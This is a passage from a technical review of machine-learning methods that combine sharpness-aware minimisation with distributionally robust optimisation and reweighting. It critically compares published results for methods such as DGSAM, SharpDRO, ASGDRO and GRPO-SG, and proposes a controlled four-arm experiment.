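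The design doesn't isolate the effect of SAM either. SAM ran with a learning rate of 0.01 and Adam with 0.001, and neither rate was chosen by a search. SAM also trained for the same number of epochs as Adam while computing two gradients per step. With so little tuning of Adam, the results are weak evidence that SAM helps under distribution shift.

Schapiro and Zhao also tested gradual adaptation, in which the model labels each of a series of intermediate datasets and retrains on its own labels. SAM's relative gain over Adam was only 0.82% in this setting. Their error bound for the setting is asymptotically no better than the existing bound for ordinary training, so it does not explain the gain.

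### Flatness-aware training on DomainBed

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, comparing several optimisers on six datasets with 20 hyperparameter trials per evaluation and model selection on the training domains. Averaged over the datasets, Adam reached 65.6%, AdamW 66.0%, AdaBelief 66.2% and AdaHessian 66.3%. SAM reached 66.4%, which is 0.8 points above Adam, the benchmark's usual optimiser, but only 0.1 above AdaHessian, the best of the other four, none of which seeks flat minima. On single datasets, the error bars were often around 1 point.

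Their own method, FAD, reached 67.6%. It penalises both SAM's sharpness and $\rho$ times the largest gradient norm within distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Near a minimum, SAM's sharpness is about $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_1$ and the new term is about $\rho^2\lambda_1$, so both are proportional to the same eigenvalue. Any benefit from combining them must come from the path that training takes, or from approximation errors that partly cancel. FAD computes four gradients per step.

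Zhang and colleagues also trained the other optimisers for longer, which makes the comparison fairer. The table gives average accuracy on four datasets and average training time.

| Optimiser | Steps | Time (seconds) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5,000 | 1,614 | 76.3 |
| Adam | 15,000 | 4,479 | 77.3 |
| SAM | 5,000 | 3,326 | 77.1 |
| SAM | 10,000 | 6,507 | 77.6 |
| FAD | 5,000 | 5,058 | 78.7 |

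Most of SAM's advantage disappears when Adam trains for longer, whereas FAD is still 1.4 points ahead of Adam with roughly equal computation.

The theory behind FAD does not show that flatness protects against shift. It bounds the error on the test domain by the training loss, the flatness penalty, the usual terms for model size and a measure of how much the training and test domains differ. It assumes that the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not. Training cannot reduce the difference between the domains, because it does not depend on the model's weights. The remaining terms are much like the bound for data from the training domain, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

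### Flat for each domain

A model can have low sharpness on the combined training data and high sharpness in each domain, because when the weights move, a rise in one domain's loss can cancel a fall in another's. The gradients of single examples can cancel in the same way when the examples share a perturbation. *DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls such points fake flat minima. The effect is weaker if the model fits every domain exactly, since the sharpness on the combined data is then at least the sharpness of the sharpest domain divided by the number of domains.

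DGSAM changes the ascent step to avoid this. It takes one batch from each training domain and moves the weights a distance $\rho$ along each domain's gradient in turn, in random order. It then recomputes the first domain's gradient, which had been computed at the unperturbed weights, and updates the original weights with the average of all the gradients. With three training domains, this takes four domain gradients, compared with three for ERM and six for SAM. A step took 22% less time than SAM's.

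The next table gives the average accuracy over five DomainBed datasets. The spread is the standard deviation across test domains, averaged over the datasets. SWAD is a form of weight averaging, like the SWA method discussed earlier.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Spread between test domains |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.8 | 11.4 |
| SAM | 64.5 | 11.2 |
| FAD | 65.3 | 12.2 |
| SWAD | 66.9 | 11.2 |
| DGSAM | 67.2 | 10.3 |
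| DGSAM + SWAD | 67.8 | 10.4 |

Song and colleagues' 0.7-point gain for SAM over ERM agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found, but the two papers disagree about which datasets show the gain. On TerraIncognita, SAM is 3.7 points below ERM in Song and colleagues' table and 1.3 points above Adam in Zhang and colleagues'. Song and colleagues took most baseline figures from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may explain the disagreement. DGSAM's margins over the baselines are uncertain for the same reason.

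DGSAM is 3.4 points better than ERM and 2.7 better than SAM, margins larger than the typical error bars. It also has the smallest spread between domains, which suggests that the harder domains benefited. By contrast, FAD raised the average but widened the spread. But DGSAM leads SWAD by only 0.3 points, and SWAD is slightly ahead on TerraIncognita and one point ahead on DomainNet. Weight averaging needs no second gradient or domain labels, so it provides much of the benefit of flatness-aware training on unseen domains with almost no extra computation.

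Song and colleagues also measured sharpness on DomainNet. On the training domains it averaged 4.79 after SAM and 2.98 after DGSAM, and on the unseen domain it was 70.59 after SAM and 42.46 after DGSAM. DGSAM therefore found flatter solutions on the training domains, as intended, but the flatness carried over only in part, since sharpness was still more than ten times as high on the unseen domain. To explain why flatness should carry over, they cite work showing that a change of domain can have the same effect on the loss as some change in the weights. That result does not guarantee that the change in the weights is shorter than $\rho$.

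On the four datasets that Kumar and colleagues used, RGD with FRR averages 70.6%. In Song and colleagues' table, the averages on the same datasets are 69.8% for SAM, 71.1% for SWAD and 71.6% for DGSAM. The figures come from different code and tuning, so differences of a point mean little. Kumar and colleagues also report that RGD raises SWAD from 68.15% to 68.63%. Their SWAD baseline is about 3 points below the figure in Song and colleagues' table and 2 below the one Zhang and colleagues got when they reran the method, so part of the gain may only make up for a weak starting point.

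## Combining the two methods

A combined method has to prepare for a change in the weights and a change in the data together. With group DRO on the data side, its objective is

$$\min_w\ \max_g\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ L_g(w+\epsilon),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss of group $g$. Swapping the two maxima changes nothing, because either order finds the highest loss over all pairs of group and perturbation. But solving the problem takes a separate perturbation for every group, and that is expensive. Most published methods save the cost by making one choice without regard to the other, and then the order matters.

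### Which choice comes first

Suppose a model with one weight is trained on two groups of examples, and the current weight is at a minimum of each group's loss. Group A has a loss of 0.50 and a curvature of 1, and group B has a loss of 0.40 and a curvature of 100. With $\rho=0.1$, the losses are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the current weight | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Highest loss within distance 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.90 |

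A method that chooses the worst group before perturbing the weight picks A, and perturbing the weight for A then gives a loss of 0.505. A method that perturbs first picks B, whose perturbed loss of 0.90 is also the joint maximum. Choosing first therefore trains on the group that is already in a flat minimum.

Perturbing first can also miss the worst pair of group and perturbation if all groups share one perturbation. Suppose a model has two weights. Group A makes up 90% of the data and has a loss of 0.50 and a curvature of 20 along the first weight. Group B makes up the other 10% and has a loss of 0.40 and a curvature of 100 along the second. The average loss then has a curvature of 18 along the first weight and 10 along the second, so the perturbation that raises it most moves the first weight. This raises A's loss to 0.60 and leaves B's at 0.40, although moving the second weight by the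 same amount would have raised B's to 0.90.

The order matters most in a network that fits every training example. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, such a network minimises both the worst-group loss and the average loss, so no group is worse than the others. At perturbed weights the losses differ again. If A and B have the curvatures of the one-weight example and a loss of zero, their perturbed losses are 0.005 and 0.50. DRO can therefore distinguish between exact fits if it reweights the data after the perturbation, but it cannot do so by itself.

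### δ-SAM: weights that only steer the perturbation

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, weight examples differently when choosing the perturbation but equally when updating the model. They wanted to approximate 1-SAM with less computation. With batches of 16, 1-SAM took about seven times as long as their method.

They assume that each example's loss curves only along its own gradient, so that its Hessian is $H_i=a_i\nabla\ell_i\nabla\ell_i^\top$ with $a_i>0$. The perturbation that 1-SAM computes for the example changes its gradient by

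$$H_i\epsilon_i=\rho\,a_i\lVert\nabla\ell_i\rVert\,\nabla\ell_i.$$

Averaged over the batch, this is proportional to the gradient of a weighted loss, with weights $g_i=a_i\lVert\nabla\ell_i\rVert$. One step of δ-SAM goes as follows.

1. Draw a small random vector $r$, shared by the whole batch, and compute each example's loss at $w$, $w+r$ and $w-r$.
2. Estimate each example's weight as $|\ell_i(w+r)+\ell_i(w-r)-2\ell_i(w)|$ divided by $|\ell_i(w+r)-\ell_i(w-r)|$, with a lower limit on the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.
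3. Move the model's weights a distance $\rho$ along the gradient of $\sum_i g_i\ell_i$.
4. Compute the gradient of the unweighted batch loss there and apply it at the original weights.

δ-SAM's example weights look like those of a DRO method, but they favour different examples. In the linear classifier from the discussion of label noise, the assumption about the Hessian holds exactly, and $g_i$ equals the length of the input times the probability that the model gives to the example's label. For inputs of length 1 and margins of 3, 0 and −2, the weights are 0.95, 0.50 and 0.12, so the mislabelled example, with margin −2, gets the smallest weight. Each example's contribution to the perturbation is its weight times the length of its gradient, or 0.05, 0.25 and 0.10. In ordinary SAM the contributions are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.88, so the mislabelled example contributes the most. δ-SAM therefore approximates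 1-SAM more closely than ordinary SAM does, but it doesn't really combine SAM with DRO.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on the GLUE tasks. BERT's average score was 82.9 with ordinary training, 83.9 with SAM and 84.7 with δ-SAM. For the larger RoBERTa model, the scores were 88.9, 89.6 and 90.1. Each figure uses the best of five runs on the development data, which favours methods whose results vary more. Zhou and colleagues also report the median run for two small tasks.

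| Task | SAM, median / best | δ-SAM, median / best | 1-SAM, median / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 86.8 / 88.2 | 87.5 / 89.5 | 88.2 / 89.7 |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 68.6 / 69.3 | 69.3 / 72.2 | 70.0 / 71.5 |

δ-SAM's median score is 0.7 points higher than SAM's on both tasks, half of 1-SAM's gain. Comparing best runs, δ-SAM gains 1.3 and 2.9 points over SAM. On a set of sentence-similarity tests, Zhou and colleagues averaged five seeds and found gains over SAM of 0.1 to 0.4 points. These improvements are small, but δ-SAM takes only about 18% more time than SAM.

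### SharpDRO: sharpness of the worst corruption level

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization*, combine group DRO with SAM directly. Their groups are levels of image corruption, from clean images (level 0) to severe noise (level 5), and the severe levels are rare in training. Their method, SharpDRO, chooses the group with the highest loss at the current weights, then minimises that group's loss plus its sharpness. This sum equals the group's highest loss within distance $\rho$ of the current weights, so SharpDRO as formulated chooses the group before perturbing the weights.

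The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, that Huang and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise for each method alone and for the two together.

| Level | Share of training images | ERM | SAM | Group DRO | SharpDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7% | 90.9 | 93.2 | 90.2 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 36.7% | 89.2 | 90.5 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 86.4 | 87.6 | 88.4 | 90.5 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 85.9 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 88.4 |
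| 4 | 1.5% | 83.5 | 80.5 | 83.0 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 78.8 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 84.7 |

SAM helps on the common levels but hurts on the rare ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the common images dominate the sharpness that SAM minimises. At level 5, SAM alone scores 3.4 points below ERM and group DRO alone scores 0.6 below, but the combination scores 5.9 above. If the separate effects added up, the combination would reach 74.8%, 9.9 points below its actual result.

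This is the best evidence that the two methods can complement each other, but it has weaknesses. Group DRO does no better than ERM on the rarest levels. Sagawa and colleagues found the same in networks that fit every training image, and a strong weight penalty might have improved its results there. The spreads over three runs are also suspiciously small. Most are 0.01 to 0.04, which, if these are percentage points, is only one to four of the 10,000 test images.

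At level 5, SharpDRO beat the best competing method by 4.2 points in this test and by 2.2 to 3.0 points in five others, which used JPEG compression or the datasets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet30. Raising $\rho$ helped on the severe levels and hurt on the mild ones. Training took about as long as with SAM.

Huang and colleagues also propose a version for data without corruption labels. It measures how much the model's confidence in an image falls when the weights move to SAM's perturbed point, and gives more weight to images with a larger fall. Sharpness therefore helps both to find the difficult images and to train on them. On CIFAR-10 with noise at level 5, this version reached 84.3%, almost as high as the version with labels. Like other methods without groups, it may give extra weight to mislabelled images, since the model's confidence in them may also be unstable.

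### What the code does, and a cheaper substitute

Holland and Hamada compared SharpDRO's objective with its public code and found that they differ. The code updates the weights by

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\Big(\nabla L(w)+\sum_s p_s\,\nabla L_s(w+\hat\epsilon)\Big),\qquad \hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert},$$

where $L_s$ is the loss at corruption level $s$ and the shares $p_s$ change by the exponential rule of group DRO, using the losses at the unperturbed weights. The perturbation follows the average gradient instead of the worst group's. The code also adds the ordinary gradient, and spreads the rest over all levels instead of putting it on the worst one.

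The shares start at one sixth each and change slowly, at a rate of 0.01, so level 5 starts with a sixth of the second gradient although it supplies only 0.3% of the images. With batches of 100, about three quarters of the steps contain no level 5 image, and in the others one or two images account for that whole sixth. Much of SharpDRO's success may therefore come from simply rebalancing the groups. Its success is not evidence for choosing the worst group and then minimising its sharpness, because the code does not do that.

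Holland and Hamada then asked whether the method still works when a model cannot fit all its training data. They repeated the experiments with a wide residual network like the original one and with a small network of two convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers. They tried six values of $\rho$, ran ten trials of each setting, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies at the six levels. With the small network, SharpDRO's balanced accuracy fell drastically on all three datasets. They show this in plots but do not tabulate the numbers.

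Their explanation fits the earlier example of a small group that competes with the majority. A large network brings the loss close to zero at every level, so it can emphasise the rare images without fitting the others much worse. A small network can fit the noisy images only by fitting the others less well.

Their alternative, COCE, needs neither corruption labels nor a second gradient. It raises the influence of high losses with a mild exponential, $z=e^{0.1\ell}$, and then minimises the average of

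$$\sqrt{(z-c)^2+1}-1,$$

which penalises values of $z$ far from a threshold $c$ on either side. If $z$ is below $c$, the gradient step raises the loss instead of lowering it. Holland and Hamada prove that a step up followed by a step down leaves a net movement much like the gradient of SAM's penalty, except that the two steps use different examples.

COCE had the best balanced accuracy on the small network and also did better on average accuracy. SharpDRO was ahead on the wide residual network. When Holland and Hamada trained the small network on clean images and tested it on corrupted ones, COCE did at least as well as SAM with half the gradient computation.

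The link to sharpness probably doesn't explain these results. Losses are never negative, so $z$ is always at least 1, while Holland and Hamada only tried values of $c$ from 0.01 to 0.5. If the code follows the paper's description, $z$ never falls below the threshold and COCE never takes a step up. It is then ordinary training with a transformed loss, like RGD. For an easy example with a loss of 0.1 and a hard one with a loss of 2.1, the transformation multiplies the gradient by about 0.05 to 0.10 and gives the hard example 1.3 to 1.6 times the weight of the easy one. In effect, COCE combines mild tilting with a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than the ERM baseline's. The lower rate could account for some of its gain and for the smaller model weights that Holland and Hamada observed. Their simpler variant, SoftAD, applies the threshold to the loss itself, so it can take steps in both directions.

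### ASGDRO: one shared perturbation, then the worst group

*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (Kim, Lim and Song, 2022) reverses the order. Its method, ASGDRO, first perturbs the weights along the gradient of the average loss, with ASAM's rescaling. It then computes every group's loss at the perturbed weights and raises the shares of the groups with the highest losses. It takes the gradient of the loss weighted by these shares, still at the perturbed weights, and applies it to the original weights. Each step computes two gradients, as in SAM.

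ASGDRO would pick the sharp group B in the one-weight example, but in the two-weight example it would miss B's steep direction, because the majority determines the direction of the shared perturbation. Kim and colleagues considered a separate perturbation for each group but rejected it. They argued that SAM's measure of sharpness depends on the size of the loss, which can differ greatly between groups, so separate perturbations could give unreliable shares.

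They argue for flatness on the grounds that a model should learn all the features that identify a class, not just one. A model that recognises ducks only by their webbed feet will miss a duck on a pond, because its feet are under water. To test this, they built a two-class dataset of digits. In the training images, colour and shape always indicate the class, and the position of a white box indicates it 95% of the time. Some test images have no colour, so the model must use the shape.

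The table gives accuracy in per cent, with worst-group accuracy in the last four rows. The last column is the combination's gain over ERM minus the sum of the gains from each method alone. A positive figure means that the methods help each other, and a negative figure means that their gains overlap.

| Test | ERM | ASAM | Group DRO | ASGDRO | Excess over the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, shape only | 57.4 ± 2.6 | 57.1 ± 1.9 | 61.4 ± 1.0 | 69.2 ± 6.2 | +8.1 |
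| Digits, shape and reversed box | 34.6 ± 9.9 | 34.8 ± 8.4 | 57.5 ± 2.1 | 66.6 ± 5.6 | +9.0 |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 72.4 | 90.6 | 91.0 | −8.3 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 43.3 | 87.2 | 90.0 | +7.3 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 61.6 | 70.0 | 71.4 | −4.2 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 68.6 | 77.7 | 79.0 | +0.6 |

The excess has no consistent sign. It also depends on a weak baseline, since Kim and colleagues copied the ERM and group DRO figures for the last four datasets from earlier papers. Idrissi and colleagues showed that tuned ERM does far better on Waterbirds and CelebA.

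Comparing ASGDRO with group DRO avoids the ERM baseline and shows gains of 0.4 to 2.8 points on the four real datasets. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, these gains are about the same size as the sampling error that Sagawa and colleagues gave for group DRO, or smaller. Together, the gains suggest that perturbing the weights improves group DRO, though by less than group DRO improves on ERM. The gain on the digits is larger, but the results also vary more between runs.

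Kim and colleagues also added ASGDRO to a method that adapts the image-and-text model CLIP to unseen domains. Average accuracy over four DomainBed datasets rose from 75.8% to 77.5%, whereas adding group DRO alone lowered it to 75.6%. They did not test the weight perturbation alone. SAM tends to help on unseen domains by itself, so the gain may come entirely from the weight perturbation.

### Sharpness for rare classes

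When classes differ greatly in size, the shared perturbation mostly raises the loss of the large ones. Suppose one class has 5,000 training images and another has 50, and their average gradients have length 1 and are at right angles. The small class then contributes 1% as much as the large one to the total gradient. With $\rho=0.1$, the shared perturbation raises the small class's loss by about 0.001, whereas a perturbation computed for that class alone would raise it by about 0.1.

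*ImbSAM* (2023) therefore perturbs the weights only for the small classes. Its loss, in the notation of *SSE-SAM* (2024), is

$$L_{\text{head}}(w)+L_{\text{tail}}(w+\epsilon_{\text{tail}}),$$

where the head is the set of large classes, the tail is the set of small ones, and $\epsilon_{\text{tail}}$ follows the gradient of the tail loss. The experiments covered long-tailed classification and the detection of anomalies from a few labelled examples. In each case ImbSAM replaced SGD in an existing method with no other change to the settings. That makes it easy to see what the swap does, but it leaves the settings tuned for SGD.

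*Focal-SAM* (2025) lists drawbacks of ImbSAM and a related method, CC-SAM. ImbSAM gives the large classes no protection against sharp minima. CC-SAM gives each class its own perturbation with its own radius, which is close to the full joint problem, but it needs at least one gradient computation per class in the batch. In practice, it perturbs only the last few layers to save time. Focal-SAM's training time per epoch was 1.3 to 1.7 times that of the reference method on four datasets.

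None of these methods is DRO in the strict sense, because they assign the extra protection by class size rather than by current loss. ImbSAM also still counts each example equally in the sum of the two losses. Using class size means that a mislabelled image cannot get more weight by having a high loss, but a large class that happens to be difficult gets no extra protection.

### RGD with SAM and with weight averaging

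An appendix to the RGD paper contains the comparison most directly relevant to the word "orthogonal". Kumar and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds for each method.

| | SGD | SAM | SAM + RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (%) | 96.80 ± 0.04 | 97.31 ± 0.05 | 97.41 ± 0.09 |

Adding RGD to SAM raises test accuracy by 0.10 points, or ten test images, and the spread of the combined method is 0.09. The gain is about two standard errors of the difference if the spreads are standard deviations between seeds, and about one if they are already standard errors. Kumar and colleagues call the gain marginal.

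The larger problem is that the table has no row for RGD alone. If RGD by itself had gained 0.10 over SGD, the gains would add up, as independent effects should. If it had gained 0.40, most of its benefit would have disappeared when it was combined with SAM. In other tests by Kumar and colleagues on clean, balanced CIFAR-10 data, RGD gained 0.15 and 0.38 points, but those figures cannot replace the missing row because the networks were much less accurate and had more room to improve.

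The appendix doesn't specify the order of operations either. RGD could compute its multipliers from the losses at the original weights or at the perturbed ones, and the perturbation could follow the weighted or the unweighted gradient. Near the end of training, the multipliers computed at the original weights are all close to 1, but the losses at the perturbed weights are larger, so the multipliers computed there can still differ.

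The same appendix reports results for adding RGD to SWAD, the form of weight averaging that did well on unseen domains. The average gain is small, and the results are mixed.

| Dataset | SWAD | SWAD + RGD |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 86.5 ± 1.0 | 87.6 ± 0.2 |
| VLCS | 76.0 ± 0.7 | 75.4 ± 1.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.3 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 0.3 |
| DomainNet | 43.8 ± 0.1 | 44.0 ± 0.1 |

Only the gain on OfficeHome is clearly larger than the spreads. SWAD tends to end in flat regions without any worst-case perturbation, so the experiment tests whether reweighting helps a model that is already in a fairly flat region. It seems to help slightly, although the SWAD baseline was weak compared with those in other papers. Again, there are no results for RGD alone.

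### Weighting tokens to lower sharpness

In language models, Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, connect weighting and sharpness in a different way. They start from GRPO, a common method of training models to reason. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program checks each answer, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. (The "group" in GRPO is this set of answers and has nothing to do with group DRO.)

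The theory behind GRPO-SG is a version of the bound that motivates SAM, with the sharpness approximated by $\rho$ times the norm of the loss gradient. SAM would lower this quantity by perturbing the weights. GRPO-SG instead multiplies each token's term in the objective by a factor that rises with the model's score for that token, so tokens that the model was unsure of, which tend to cause large gradients, count for less.

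GRPO-SG therefore weights the data in the opposite direction to DRO, which would emphasise the parts that the model finds hard. Its weights are closer to those that 1-SAM gives in a linear classifier. GRPO-SG shows that reweighting the data can substitute for perturbing the model's weights, and this requires one gradient per step instead of two. But GRPO-SG does not protect against a change in the mix of questions.

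The reported gains are large. On a set of logic puzzles, a model with 3 billion weights improved from 0.42 to 0.63. Average exact-match accuracy in question answering with tools rose from 13.84% to 27.29%, and gains on mathematics benchmarks averaged 2.7 to 6.0%. Le and colleagues also report smoother gradient lengths during training, which they take as support for the sharpness explanation. This is weak evidence, because halving every token's factor would halve the gradient of the main term without making any minimum flatter. The gain may instead come from smaller, steadier steps. A comparison with GRPO at a lower learning rate, or with the same factors assigned to tokens at random, would help separate the two explanations.

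The DRO-based language-model methods discussed earlier, such as group DRO for reasoning, do not perturb the weights. GRPO-SG does not test whether perturbing them would add to these methods' gains.

### Where the parts should help each other

The case for combining the two methods is strongest when a network fits all its training data and some groups are small, because only the gap between training and test accuracy is left to reduce. SAM is meant to narrow that gap, but its shared perturbation mostly benefits the majority group. If the training algorithm measures group losses after the perturbation, it gives more weight to the sharper groups, which are likely to be the small ones.

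Kim and colleagues found results consistent with this on Waterbirds when they estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian separately for the majority and minority groups.

| Method | Majority | Minority | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 990 | 4,894 | 2,265 |
| ASAM | 972 | 5,475 | 2,624 |
| Group DRO | 131 | 447 | 353 |
| ASGDRO | 107 | 342 | 279 |

After ERM, the loss of the minority group is about five times as sharp as that of the majority. ASAM alone hardly changes this. Most of the flattening comes from group DRO, although its formula contains no sharpness term, and ASGDRO lowers the minority group's sharpness by a further 23%. A likely reason is that ERM leaves the minority images poorly or barely fitted, where the loss curves steeply. The eigenvalue used to measure sharpness also depends on the scale of the weights, which the different recipes may have changed, and ASAM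 does not aim to reduce sharpness in this form. Even so, these results are a reason not to treat flatness as SAM's contribution and group performance as DRO's.

### Where they should conflict

The two methods conflict most clearly on mislabelled examples. DRO raises the influence of these examples and SAM slows their memorisation, so combining the methods may undo part of SAM's benefit. The table illustrates this for the linear classifier with ten correctly labelled examples at margin 3 and one mislabelled example at margin −2. It gives the total pull of the correctly labelled examples and of the mislabelled one on the shared weight, with $C=1$ for 1-SAM and $\tau=1$ for RGD.

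| Method | Towards the correct labels | Towards the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 1-SAM | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 1-SAM with RGD's multipliers | 1.22 | 1.57 |

1-SAM turns the step towards the correct labels, but RGD turns it back. Computing RGD's multipliers at the perturbed weights doesn't change this, because the mislabelled example's multiplier is already at the cap.

The conflict is a prediction from a simple model, and real networks may behave differently. Reweighting accounted for only a small part of 1-SAM's gain on noisy labels in a deep network, and RGD did much better than ERM on flipped labels in its own paper, for reasons that its derivation does not explain. Kumar and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 could not reveal the conflict because they report no flipped labels in it. Group DRO should be less affected, since one wrong label changes only the average of its group.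 But in a group as small as the 56 waterbirds on land, a few wrong labels would still matter, and they would influence a perturbation computed for that group alone.

The two methods also conflict when the model is too small to fit all the data, because lowering sharpness cannot remove DRO's trade-off between the majority and the hard cases. SharpDRO's collapse on Holland and Hamada's small network is consistent with this, but they did not run group DRO and SAM separately in that test, so either could have caused the collapse.

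### The experiment still missing

A proper test of the claim that SAM and RGD can be merged needs four arms: ERM, SAM alone, RGD alone, and both. The test should measure the excess, which is the gain over ERM from using both methods minus the sum of their separate gains, as in the table for ASGDRO. An excess near zero would mean that the gains add up, and a negative one that they overlap. SharpDRO's ablation has four such arms, but it uses group DRO instead of RGD, and its code mixes in an ordinary gradient.

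The first requirement is equal computation. ERM and RGD should therefore train both for the same number of epochs as the arms with SAM and for twice as many, and the better result should count.

Equal tuning is harder to arrange. If SAM has six candidate values of $\rho$ and RGD has six of $\tau$, the combination has 36 pairs, and the best of 36 noisy validation scores tends to look better than the best of six. The other arms therefore need 36 trials as well, which could also vary the learning rate and the weight penalty. The final comparison should use fresh seeds.

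The number of seeds also matters, because the effects are small. The excess combines four averages, so it is noisier than any one of them. With spreads like those in the CIFAR-10 table, and an assumed spread of 0.07 for the missing arm, its standard error with five seeds would be about 0.06 points. Only an excess of more than about 0.12 points would be distinguishable from noise, and that threshold is larger than the whole gain Kumar and colleagues found. With 20 seeds, the standard error would be about 0.03 points.

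CIFAR-10 with clean labels is also a poor test, because little error remains and neither the helpful nor the harmful case arises. The same four arms would be more informative on data with small groups, on data with flipped labels, and with a network too small to fit its training set. In each setting, SAM with RGD should run in both orders, once with the multipliers taken from the original weights and once with them taken from the perturbed weights. If the reasoning about exact fits is right, taking them from the perturbed weights should do better on small groups late in training.
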